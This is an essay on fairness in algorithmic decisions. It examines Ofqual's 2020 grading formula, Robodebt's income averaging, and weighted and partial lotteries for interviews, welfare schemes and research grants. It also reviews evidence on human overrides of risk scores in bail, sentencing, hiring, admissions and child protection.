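The expected results came from a national table showing how students with similar grades at 16 usually did at A-level. In the subject used as an example, 36.1% of students in the top tenth at 16 got an A*, compared with 9.2% in the next tenth. The weight r was lower if many students' earlier grades were missing.

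Ofqual worked through an example of a school with 35 students and an r of 0.89:

| | Past results | Expected in past years | Expected this year | Prediction | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6.7% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 7.9% | 3 |
| C or better | 74.2% | 62.6% | 68.1% | 79.1% | 28 |
| E or better | 95.5% | 95.9% | 97.5% | 96.9% | 34 |

The school then filled these places in rank order. The top three students got an A*, and the student in 35th place got a U, which is a fail. The formula did not use her teacher's estimate of her grade, and no examiner looked at her work or any other student's. Her results at 16 counted only towards the prediction for the whole group. A last step moved some students near a grade boundary to bring the national totals to the intended levels.

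Her fail was based on earlier students' results. Four of the 89 grades at her school in the previous three years had been fails, so the formula predicted about one that year. Earlier results could also keep an outstanding student from getting an A* if nobody at the school had recently got one. Ofqual also chose not to account for whether a school had been improving.

Ofqual chose the formula after testing several against the 2019 results and finding that it predicted them best. Excluding the smallest groups, it put more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But Ofqual assumed in these tests that teachers would rank their students correctly, and even a one-grade error can make someone lose a university place.

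Ofqual's grading algorithm was also not fully uniform. Where a school had few students in a subject, its past results were too unreliable to use in the same way, so Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' generous estimates. Private schools benefited more from this exception because they tend to have smaller classes.

When students received their results on 13 August, about 39% of the grades were lower than their teachers had estimated. After four days of protests, the government abandoned the formula. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

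### A year divided by 26

In 2015, Australia began a welfare program that became known as Robodebt. It compared the income people had reported to the benefits office with their yearly income in tax records. Australian law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax records didn't contain this information, so the program divided each person's yearly income evenly across the fortnights.

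Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (The real formula was similar but more complicated.) A fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then has no work and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights. She earns $26,000 a year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| While she claims the benefit | Real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
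| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |

She correctly received $6,500, but the program calculates that she owes the government $5,850. Averaging is reliable only for people with a steady income, and many people who claim benefits for part of a year don't have one.

Before Robodebt, staff usually investigated such mismatches, for example by asking employers for pay records. The new system left this work to claimants. If they didn't reply, or no longer had payslips from years earlier, the averaged figure could stand.

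In November 2019 the Federal Court declared one such debt invalid, and the government agreed. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

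### Was uniformity to blame?

An ordinary exam is at least as uniform as Ofqual's formula, since everyone answers the same questions under the same conditions. People criticize exams for many reasons, but a student who writes a better answer gets a better mark. Under the formula, she could raise her place in the ranking by working hard, but the grade attached to that place depended mostly on the results of students who had already left the school. She had the same problem as the honest concertgoer, and she would still have had it if Ofqual had used a different formula for every school.

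Robodebt's main fault was that it used a bad rule when better evidence existed, not that it was uniform. A program that applied the legal formula to everyone's real fortnightly income would have been just as uniform and given the fruit picker the right answer. Ofqual's position was harder because no exam results existed and the obvious alternative, teachers' estimates, was unfair in a different way. After the government adopted those estimates, students with strict teachers were at a disadvantage compared with equally good students with generous teachers.

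A better appeal system would have helped the fruit picker more than the student, because the fruit picker could show her payslips if she still had them, while the student could not prove what she would have scored in an exam that never took place. At first, only schools could appeal, and they could not do so on the grounds of a student's own ability. Ofqual offered the student a chance to sit the exam in the autumn. This was the only way to get real evidence about her, but it came too late for many university courses.

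An appeal can also correct one person's decision while leaving the rule in place. From 2017, members of an Australian tribunal ruled in individual cases that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge these rulings in a higher court, and it kept using averaging on other people for more than two years.

Uniformity did increase the scale of both failures. A caseworker who misunderstood averaging would have harmed only her own clients, whereas Robodebt made the same mistake about hundreds of thousands of people. But because so many people had the same complaint, they could organize, sue and protest, and a single decision could end the practice for all of them. If thousands of caseworkers had each made different mistakes, there might never have been a royal commission.

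### Can a language model make exceptions?

In 2022, Cen and Raghavan wrote that most, if not all, data-driven rules have fixed inputs. A formula with no field for whether a defendant cares for an elderly parent can't take this into account, as a judge who learns of it can. Language models have since largely removed this limit. A model's input can include a claimant's letter in which she explains that she picks fruit for half the year, or an assessor's note that someone has lost a foot. The model can also generate follow-up questions, as Jabarian and Henkel's AI interviewer did.

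This weakens the first version of the objection, that uniform rules ignore relevant evidence. It also weakens the excuse that nobody has time to look at evidence of a person's choices. Some arguments against older tools may not apply. Jorgensen, for example, sets aside algorithms that decide a case on the total evidence, because they raise very different problems.

But a model that reads the whole file may still give the facts the wrong weight. Aristotle's judge must respect the law but also see when following it would defeat its purpose. Katz and Zamir tested something close to this in an experiment, and only the human participants balanced law against justice. Better models or instructions may change this result, but the experiment shows that access to the facts is not enough for equity.

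Flexible reading also makes decisions harder to foresee. An applicant can look up a published list of criteria, but she can't know which sentence in her letter will most affect a model's decision. Her writing style may matter too, as it did for the résumés in Chen and Xiao's study. A language model may therefore do better than a fixed formula by Eidelson's standard and worse by Jorgensen's. It would not satisfy Binns, who thinks individual justice needs a human being.

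If one model processes every file, it could at least make exceptions more evenly than thousands of officials do, so that two fruit pickers with similar letters both avoid being charged a false debt. But if the model doesn't treat some unusual situation as a reason for an exception, people in that situation will get the same wrong answer from every office that uses it.

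## Should some decisions be made by lottery?

Creel and Hellman proposed that when employers share a model, each employer's program should make some of its choices at random, so that the model's mistakes are less likely to get the same people rejected everywhere they apply. Institutions sometimes use lotteries because they want to be fair, even though choosing at random may seem to bring back the arbitrariness that algorithms were supposed to remove. Lotteries have decided who got a place at some public schools and medical schools, and who received certain Covid-19 treatments.

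### Claims and chances

The philosopher John Broome's 1990 paper *Fairness* sets out the best-known argument for such lotteries. It rests on the idea of a claim, which is a reason to give someone a good because it is owed to them. If a kidney would do one patient more good than another, that is a reason to give it to her, but in Broome's view nobody owes it to her for that reason. A claim is weaker than a right. A patient's right to his own liver settles who gets it, even if someone else would benefit more. Patients' claims to a donated kidney compete, and each patient's claim remains even if somebody else gets the kidney. Need, desert and agreements can all create claims.

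In Broome's theory, fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have equal claims to some money, they should get equal shares. A kidney cannot be divided this way. If two patients have waited equally long and are alike in every other way that matters, simply picking one overrides the other's claim. Tossing a coin still leaves one patient without a kidney, but it gives each an equal chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim.

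Broome doesn't think we should always do what is fairest. In one of his examples, a commander has to send one soldier on a mission that will probably kill her. One soldier is more likely than the others to carry it out well, but no more likely to survive. Broome thinks all the soldiers have an equal claim to stay behind, so fairness requires a lottery, but he accepts that the success of the mission may matter more.

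He then extends the argument to unequal claims. If equal claims call for equal chances, he finds it implausible that people should have "no chance at all when their claims fall only a little below equality". He therefore proposes a weighted lottery, a random draw in which a stronger claim brings a greater chance:

chance = strength of the person's claim / total strength of all the claims

Suppose three programmers with claims of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 apply to the same ten firms, and each firm has one interview to offer. The claims add up to 1.5, so in a lottery weighted by claims, the weakest applicant's chance at each firm is 0.4 / 1.5, or 27%.

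| Strength of claim | Chance at each firm | Chance of no interviews from ten separate draws | Interviews if all ten firms use a fixed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.6% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.7% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 27% | 4.5% | 0 |

The weakest applicant has a 73% chance of missing out at each firm, so her chance of missing out at all ten is about 4.5%. Under a fixed ranking she would always miss out, and so would the second applicant, whose claim is nearly as strong as the winner's. Under the lottery, the strongest applicant gets four interviews on average instead of ten. The firms have to hold separate draws, because if they all used a single draw, one person would again get every interview.

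Setting the weights takes more information than ranking the applicants. Suppose a firm used a language model's scores as the strengths of the applicants' claims. The programmer's résumé scored 72 and the version without three required skills scored 59.5, so the less qualified applicant would win 45% of the time. The scores put the two résumés in the right order, but nothing suggests that one applicant's claim is about four-fifths as strong as the other's. Some philosophers reject Broome's theory because they doubt that anyone can calculate such weights.

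### A life against a little finger

Hooker (2005), in *Fairness*, accepts lotteries between equal claims but thinks weighted lotteries can be unfair. He imagines one dose of a medicine that you need to save your life and he needs to save his little finger. If a life is about a thousand times as important as a finger, Broome's formula gives him a chance of roughly one in a thousand. Hooker asks how it could be right to risk your life at all for his finger. Likewise, if you deserve something four times as much as he does, he sees no need for a draw that he would win 20% of the time, and writes that "letting the stronger claim win seems completely fair".

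Broome could answer that the importance of saving a life outweighs fairness here, as the success of the mission might. But this answer assumes that the man with the injured finger suffers some small unfairness when the dying patient gets the medicine, and it is hard to see what that unfairness is. Hooker also has a simpler explanation, that a coin toss is fair between equal claims because equal chances are the best substitute when people can't have equal shares. That explanation doesn't support weighted lotteries.

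His example is much less persuasive when claims are close. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a new kidney and another has 49%, a rule that always chooses the first seems to give too much weight to two percentage points. A lottery could fit both intuitions if it gave similar chances to people with similar claims, but no chance to someone whose claim is far weaker than the others'.

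Another complaint is that Broome's theory considers only how people fare compared with each other. Hooker imagines owing Jack and Jill £50 each and burning all his money. Both get nothing, which is the same share of what he owes them, so by Broome's standard he has treated them fairly. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, also criticizes this restriction. *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that any duty to satisfy people's claims would need a different basis from fairness. Whatever one calls that duty, a lottery can't excuse an institution for creating the shortage. If a benefits office could afford to pay everyone who qualifies but held a fair draw for half the payments, the losers would still have a serious complaint.

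### Do job applicants have claims to a chance?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan consider whether Broome's theory counts against a shared algorithm that gives some people no chance of a job. They reply that job applicants, unlike the two kidney patients, usually have unequal claims because some would do the work better. Broome defends giving weaker claims a chance only by saying that the alternative is implausible, and Hedden and Raghavan don't find it so. Perhaps fairness requires hiring the best candidate, a view Hooker shares about jobs.

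It may seem unfair for the same people to keep winning. Hedden and Raghavan answer that when claims are based on need, winning once usually weakens a person's next claim. With jobs, winning often strengthens the next claim because the person gains experience, and this can add to what Eidelson calls patterned inequality.

In their other reply, they assume that Broome's theory is correct. Suppose two applicants should have chances of 90% and 10%. A fixed ranking gives them 100% and 0%, so each chance is off by 10 percentage points. A coin toss gives each of them 50%, which is off by 40 points. A system that gives everyone a chance can therefore be further from fair chances than one that gives some people none.

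This is a good argument against assuming that the accidental variety of many firms' algorithms is fair. But it doesn't count against a lottery with the right weights, and it works only when claims differ greatly in strength. For the three programmers, a fixed ranking gives chances that differ from the fair ones by 60, 33 and 27 percentage points, while a lottery that ignored their claims would be off by only about 7, 0 and 7.

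Creel and Hellman argue for randomizing because being excluded from most of a sector harms applicants, so their case doesn't depend on whether applicants have claims in Broome's sense. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel prefers random choices by each firm to a mixture of fixed algorithms in a later manuscript. One advantage is that separate draws are independent, whereas models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

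### Drawing lots near the threshold

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) develop the idea into a detailed proposal. They give two reasons for lotteries. The first, which comes from Broome, is that a fixed choice overrides the claims of everyone below the threshold. The second is that algorithms only estimate how strong people's claims are, and a fixed choice treats those estimates as certain.

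A full weighted lottery would be open to Hooker's objection, so they also propose a partial one. Suppose 200 people apply for 50 interviews. The firm interviews the top 25 without a draw, enters the next 50 in a weighted lottery for the other 25 interviews, and rejects the remaining 125.

If three firms shared a ranking and each interviewed its top 50, all three would reject the same 150 people. If each firm instead held its own partial lottery, the 50 people in the middle group would have about a one in two chance at each firm, and only about 6 of them would be rejected by all three. The total rejected by every firm would fall from 150 to about 131. The firms would still hold only 150 interviews, so people ranked 26th to 50th would lose some of theirs to people ranked 51st to 75th. If the firms were filling jobs instead of interviews, the lotteries would not change the number of people left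 out.

Jain and colleagues simulated this with many sets of invented claims, and measured the loss to decision-makers as the fall in the share of selected people who turn out to be good choices. In one simulation, each decision-maker selected a quarter of the applicants. Partial lotteries could reduce the systemic exclusion rate by more than 20%, with a loss of about 2%, when there were at least three decision-makers.

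### Unemployment in Switzerland

Jain and colleagues also used real records of unemployed people in Switzerland from 2003. The task was to allocate places on schemes such as job training to people who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. To see what happens without help, the researchers used the records of 78,294 people who had received none, 44% of whom were out of work for at least a year. They trained models to predict who would be out of work that long, and compared several ways of giving places to a quarter of the people in the test data.

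One method was the partial lottery near the threshold. Another used predictive multiplicity by holding a lottery where models disagreed. The researchers trained 11 models, each on a random half of the data. Anyone whom all 11 ranked in the top quarter got a place. The remaining places went by lottery to people whom at least one model had ranked there, weighted by the number of models that had done so, so someone chosen by six models had twice the weight of someone chosen by three.

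| Type of model | Places filled by lottery | Accuracy of a fixed choice | Accuracy of a lottery where models disagree | Accuracy of a lottery near the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

Accuracy means the share of places that went to people who stayed unemployed for at least a year. Even the fixed choice gave more than a third of the places to people who didn't. With random forests, the program could fill nearly a third of its places by lottery and lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Single decision trees, which sort people by a series of yes-or-no questions, changed so much with the training data that three-quarters of the places went into the draw. A random forest averages many such trees, which removed much of the disagreement. An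 office with unstable models might therefore do better to combine them before considering a lottery.

A third method held a lottery among outliers, people unlike almost anyone in the training data. All outliers had an equal chance at the places that some of them would otherwise have received. This affected only 1–3% of the places and reduced accuracy slightly more than a lottery near the threshold did. It is also harder to defend by Broome's standard, because an outlier with an apparently very weak claim gets the same chance as one with an apparently strong claim.

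In simulations with several decision-makers, all three methods reduced systemic exclusion by much more than they reduced accuracy. The best method depended on the type of model and the number of places. The experiment assumes that people who would be unemployed longest have the strongest claims. If some of them would gain little from training, while others would find work because of it, a different ranking might be fairer and more useful.

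### Does uncertainty justify a lottery?

Jain and colleagues suggest that an institution that adopts a lottery may never have had the accuracy it appears to give up, because its estimates were too imprecise to rank people near the threshold. This seems right as a reason to doubt that the ranking is worth defending, but it doesn't show that a lottery would choose better people.

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove that if a decision-maker has a complete and correct model of how likely each outcome is, some fixed choice always does at least as well on average as any lottery. Suppose one applicant has a 55% chance of succeeding in a job and another has a 50% chance. Choosing the first gives the employer a 55% chance of a successful hire, and any lottery between them gives a chance between 50% and 55%. Although the employer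 is very uncertain about both applicants, a lottery can't improve its chance of hiring someone who succeeds.

The result changes if the employer can't put reliable probabilities on the outcomes. Suppose reviewers' scores for two grant proposals overlap so much that either could be better, and nobody can say how likely each possibility is. A funder that always picks the first may be wrong every time. If it tosses a coin, it has an even chance of picking the better one, whichever that is. Goldberg and colleagues designed a lottery called MERIT that extends this guarantee to many proposals by maximizing the expected number of top proposals it selects in the worst case. The case for a lottery therefore has to rest on fairness, protection against the worst case or some practical benefit, not on uncertainty alone.

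### Why not leave it to human inconsistency?

Human decisions already involve a lot of chance, as the two hiring managers who disagreed about Docker show. Jain and colleagues argue that keeping the managers is no substitute for a formal lottery as a way to spread opportunities, because human inconsistency doesn't give people chances that match their claims. Prejudice can concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups even when individual decisions vary. Unlike a manager's moods, a lottery can also be designed to account for how claims are distributed and where predictions are least certain.

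They also exclude criminal justice. A court should try to establish whether the accusation against each defendant is true, not compare defendants with one another. If ten innocent people are on trial, the court can acquit all ten, so no shortage requires a lottery. The same reasoning seems to cover asylum and welfare benefits where the law protects or pays everyone who qualifies. Random assignment gave Colombians in Miami an equal chance of getting the lenient judge, but any who were refugees were owed asylum whichever judge they got.

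Bail is a harder case if a city has a fixed number of jail places and ranks defendants by risk, because one person's release can depend on the other defendants' risk. But a lottery would still put people in jail partly by luck, and Jain and colleagues' argument about procedural rights applies here too.

### Lotteries for research money

Science funders have gone further with partial lotteries than most employers. New Zealand's Health Research Council adopted one in 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation followed in 2019. The British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the European Research Council now use them too. Funders often say they use lotteries to save time, because a panel can "agree to disagree" about proposals near the funding line instead of arguing over tiny differences. The NeurIPS reviewers' poor record at ranking good papers suggests that such arguments achieve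 little.

Many of these funders reject proposals below a minimum standard and give the rest equal chances in a lottery. An outstanding proposal can then lose to a barely adequate one, which is the kind of result Hooker objects to. The Swiss foundation instead estimates a range of plausible quality for each proposal. It funds those whose whole range is above the funding line, rejects those whose whole range is below it, and holds a lottery among the others.

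Sharp cut-offs can bring back the luck that the lottery was supposed to reduce. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) gives an example with eight proposals and two grants. The best proposal gets one grant, and the next two each have a 50% chance of the other. If one reviewer raises the fourth-best proposal's score by one point, that proposal joins the draw. Its chance rises from zero to 33%, and the other two proposals' chances fall from 50% to 33%.

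The researchers then simulated choosing which accepted papers at NeurIPS and ICLR would get a talk, and looked for the most damaging one-point changes in the real reviews. One such change could alter a paper's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points, both under the Swiss method and under MERIT, their own earlier design. Most one-point changes would presumably matter less.

Their solution, the Clipped Linear Lottery, makes the chance rise steadily with the score:

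chance = slope × score + adjustment, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

A proposal's chance of a grant is its score multiplied by a slope, plus an adjustment, and is kept between 0% and 100%. The funder chooses the slope, and a computer finds the adjustment that makes the chances add up to the number of grants. Suppose four proposals score 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, there are two grants, and the slope is 2. The adjustment is −0.6, and the chances are 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%. If a reviewer changes their mind and the third score drops from 0.7 to 0.65, the adjustment becomes −0.55. The third proposal's chance falls to 75% and the second's rises to 25%.

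This lottery also avoids much of Hooker's objection, because very strong candidates are certain to win, very weak ones have no chance, and people with similar scores always have similar chances. But somebody still has to choose the slope. As it gets steeper, the lottery goes from giving everyone nearly equal chances to nearly following a fixed ranking. Goldberg and colleagues prove that, for a given limit on how much one review can change people's chances, no other method does much better at picking high-scoring candidates in the worst case.

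There is some early evidence about who benefits from funding lotteries. The British Academy extended its trial after applicants and award holders became more diverse, and a 2025 study linked a German funding line's use of a lottery before peer review to more women and lower estimated costs. Diversity among applicants can change for other reasons, though, and neither result shows whether the lotteries funded better research.

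### Would applicants accept it?

Surveys cited by Goldberg and colleagues found that most scientists with doctorates support some randomness in grant funding. They may be unusually receptive, since they apply for money many times in a career and know from experience how much reviewers disagree. Grant lotteries also usually include only proposals that experts have already judged good enough.

Other groups have been less willing. A lottery for school places in Brighton and Hove, England, caused considerable public outcry. *Systemizing Multiplicity* reports a dislike of deliberate randomness, which suggests that job applicants might object too. Most people apply for few jobs that they badly want, so telling them that luck evens out over many draws may not console them.

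A lottery's design probably affects how people react to it, but the evidence is thin. Goldberg and colleagues leave open whether reviewers and applicants would see a smoother lottery as more legitimate than one with sharp cut-offs. Applicants would also need a way to check that the draw was honest, because an employer could favour someone and blame the result on chance.

A lottery would at least allow an honest explanation. The firm could tell the programmer that she was good enough to enter the draw, that her chance was 40% and that she lost. This would not help her improve her next application, but it might stop her from spending a month learning Docker unnecessarily.

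## Does a human with the final say make decisions fairer?

Most institutions that use algorithms for serious decisions leave the final say to a judge, social worker or manager, who sees a score or recommendation and may depart from it. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* gives two reasons for this arrangement. A person can correct the algorithm when the data are wrong or the case is unusual, and people may see individual judgment by a human as morally better and more legitimate. But when people can override the algorithm, the outcome may again depend on which person decides the case.

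### Two scores for the same applicant

Equally accurate models often disagree about the same person, and a human reviewer could either let that arbitrariness affect the decision or prevent it from doing so. Lee, Alvero, Kizilcec and Joachims (2026) tested which happens in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, an experiment at a highly selective American university. The university had stopped requiring admission tests during the pandemic while applications rose, so it gave admissions officers a score to help them decide which files needed attention.

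The researchers trained two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, one on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. Both rated applicants from 1 to 10, with 10 for the tenth of applicants most likely to get in. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different ratings to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the officers saw one model's rating, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from.

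Among the 14,305 applicants with two different ratings, some therefore had the luck of the higher one:

| Which model gave the higher rating | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the lower rating | Admitted when officers saw the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7,166 | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Model 2 | 7,139 | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Either | 14,305 | 4.0% | 4.4% |

The overall difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance, and it didn't grow steadily as the models disagreed more. When Model 2's rating was five steps higher, officers admitted 4.7% of applicants shown with the lower rating and none of those shown with the higher one. Applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model had a better chance of admission, but the average effect among them was also only about half a percentage point.

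The experiment rules out an average effect of more than about one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a one-point effect would still raise an applicant's chance by about a quarter. The officers did not let the rating decide for them, but it could have had a modest influence.

Lee and colleagues also can't tell whether the officers ignored the ratings or used them while discounting small differences. Applicants with higher ratings got in more often, but the models had learned to predict the officers' choices, so this would have happened even if nobody had looked at the ratings. The university presented the ratings as a rough guide and didn't recommend decisions or set a threshold. A recruiter who sees only the applicants that a program lets through has much less opportunity to disregard the program.

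The experiment doesn't show that the final decisions were free of luck, because it didn't test whether other officers would have admitted the same people. The officers may have blocked one source of arbitrariness while adding their own.

### What judges do with a risk score

Courts have produced the most evidence on how people use algorithmic advice. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment uses a defendant's age and criminal record to score the risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and the county's system turns the scores into a recommendation. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and recommendation only when the case number was even.

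In the first year's 1,891 cases, the judge released 705 people in each group, about 75%, on a signed promise to return. Equal totals could hide changes in who was released, so Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, examined the decisions more closely. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases without the printout and 75% with it, but they were no more accurate with it. Following the recommendation every time would have been worse, mainly because the system recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble if released.

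In this trial, then, discretion protected defendants from an overly harsh program. But the trial evaluated only one judge, and other judges given the same kind of score have erred by being harsher than it recommended. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in Utah with 9,855 cases, in which judges decided from paper files without a hearing. When judges did not see the assessment, 52.7% of all cases ended in cash bail for someone the system would have recommended releasing. Seeing the assessment reduced this to 46.1%, but judges still set cash bail for about 72% of the people the system recommended releasing.

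A recommendation can change decisions even when it contains no new information about risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a change in Kentucky, where judges had long seen whether a defendant's risk was low (0–5 points), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24), but not the score itself. A pending case added 7 points, and an earlier failure to appear, an earlier misdemeanor conviction and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2 each. A defendant with all four had 13 points and was rated moderate risk. If they also couldn't prove that they had enough to live on, they got one more point and were rated high risk.

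In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not require money from low- and moderate-risk defendants. Before the law, 90% of cases fell into these two groups, but judges released only 32% of those defendants without money bail, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). Albright compared how decisions changed for defendants with risk scores just below and just above the line between 13 and 14 points, since only those below it got the new recommendation. After Albright adjusted for the fact that some judges may have ignored the risk levels until the law made them look, the recommendation itself still made judges 30–40% more likely to waive money bail in cases near the line.

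Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed who would get the blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but if the judge jails someone who would have come back to court, nobody finds out. A judge who follows an official recommendation to release can share the blame with the legislature.

*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites earlier research by Albright showing that Kentucky's judges disregarded recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The reform increased racial disparities in pretrial release, even though defendants with the same score received the same recommendation.

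### When is an override a mistake?

Virginia's experience shows why it can be hard to tell whether judges use their discretion badly. In the early 2000s the state added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines, hoping to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just on either side of the cut-off. Those who narrowly qualified for an alternative to jail or prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people the guidelines recommended for diversion.

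The score led to longer sentences for high-risk people and shorter ones for low-risk people, without changing how many went to prison. If this had put the most dangerous offenders in prison, reoffending should have fallen, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. They think this is partly because judges were lenient towards young defendants. People under 23 had high scores because youth is one of the best predictors of crime. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older people's, but it rose by only 4.

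These overrides made the decisions less effective at preventing crime. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame, and the score measured only risk. A judge who is lenient towards a 19-year-old may be pursuing a legitimate aim that the algorithm left out. Stevenson and Doleac also found that, in the courts that relied on the score most, judges were more lenient towards high-risk white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score, which is much harder to defend.

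Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where this ambiguity is smaller, because bail judges there may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70 of 100 defendants, for example, they compared the misconduct rate among those 70 with the expected rate among the 70 whom the algorithm rated safest. Using the same release rate separates poor predictions from a preference for leniency. They used the random assignment of judges to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

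The algorithm did better than 90% of the judges. Nearly 70% made overrides no better than random, and on average the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, notes that the sample had only 62 judges, so this group contains about six people.

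Hiring managers seem to have a similar problem. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they liked. The typical worker in these jobs left after 99 days. Workers hired after firms introduced the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired before.

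The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. The 445 managers made about 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Workers hired by managers who made more exceptions left sooner, and there was no sign that they were more productive. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have hired better workers.

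Hoffman and his co-authors could see who was hired but not who received an offer. Some apparent exceptions may therefore have occurred because every green applicant turned down an offer. The researchers tried to account for this by comparing managers who faced similar applicants. Their result is about managers' overall habits, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake.

### Where human judgment helped

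Child protection offers more encouraging evidence. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use an algorithm's score when they decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Cheng, Stapleton and their colleagues compared the staff's choices with a simulation in which the algorithm alone decided. They had to repeat the analysis after the county sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, give the new results:

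| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the algorithm | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Algorithm alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The staff's decisions had a much smaller racial gap than the algorithm's would have. But the gap had been almost as small before they started using the algorithm, so the staff mostly kept the tool from widening it. A smaller gap also isn't necessarily fairer, since an investigation can protect a child as well as burden a family. The algorithm was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the staff in the original analysis, but 2 points less accurate in the corrected one. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show which was better.

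*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence because it reports a randomized trial that measured what happened to the children. Teams of about five social workers in another county decided which families to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 reported families, and for a randomly selected group of them, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 predicting how likely the authorities were to remove a child from home within two years.

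Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score. The teams didn't achieve this by investigating more families or by simply investigating those with high scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score spared them a search through each family's history and left more time to discuss what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have alone, but they had to infer this because the algorithm didn't decide any cases by itself.

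Access to the score also reduced investigations of Black children with low scores, who had previously been investigated much more often than similar children. Human judgment, in turn, seems to have limited the algorithm's unfairness, because relying on the algorithm alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children. The result for Black children needs more caution because they made up only 4% of the children in the trial.

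People can sometimes catch plain errors too. Lee and colleagues describe a study by De-Arteaga and others in which child-welfare staff were less likely to follow a score when the computer had displayed the wrong one, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. But they also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. Giving someone the power to correct mistakes therefore doesn't mean they will reliably catch them.

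### What makes discretion work?

The best explanation for these differences is that some people have relevant information the algorithm lacks and know how to use it, while others don't. The child-protection teams knew what the caller had just reported, while the algorithm's score came only from past records. In the mid-Atlantic city, the best and worst judges used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became harsher with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

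Feedback probably matters as well, but judges and managers get none about the people they jail or reject. This may be why the best and worst judges had about as much experience as each other. If practice alone taught people when to override an algorithm, the more experienced judges should have been better at it.

People with discretion but too little time can end up guessing. Bail judges often decide in minutes, and in Utah they did so without hearing from the defendant. The child-protection teams also had only minutes for each family, but they discussed cases together and the score left them with less to look up. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, and equity improved more in larger teams. However, none of these studies randomly varied feedback or workload, so it is only a plausible guess that these factors are important.

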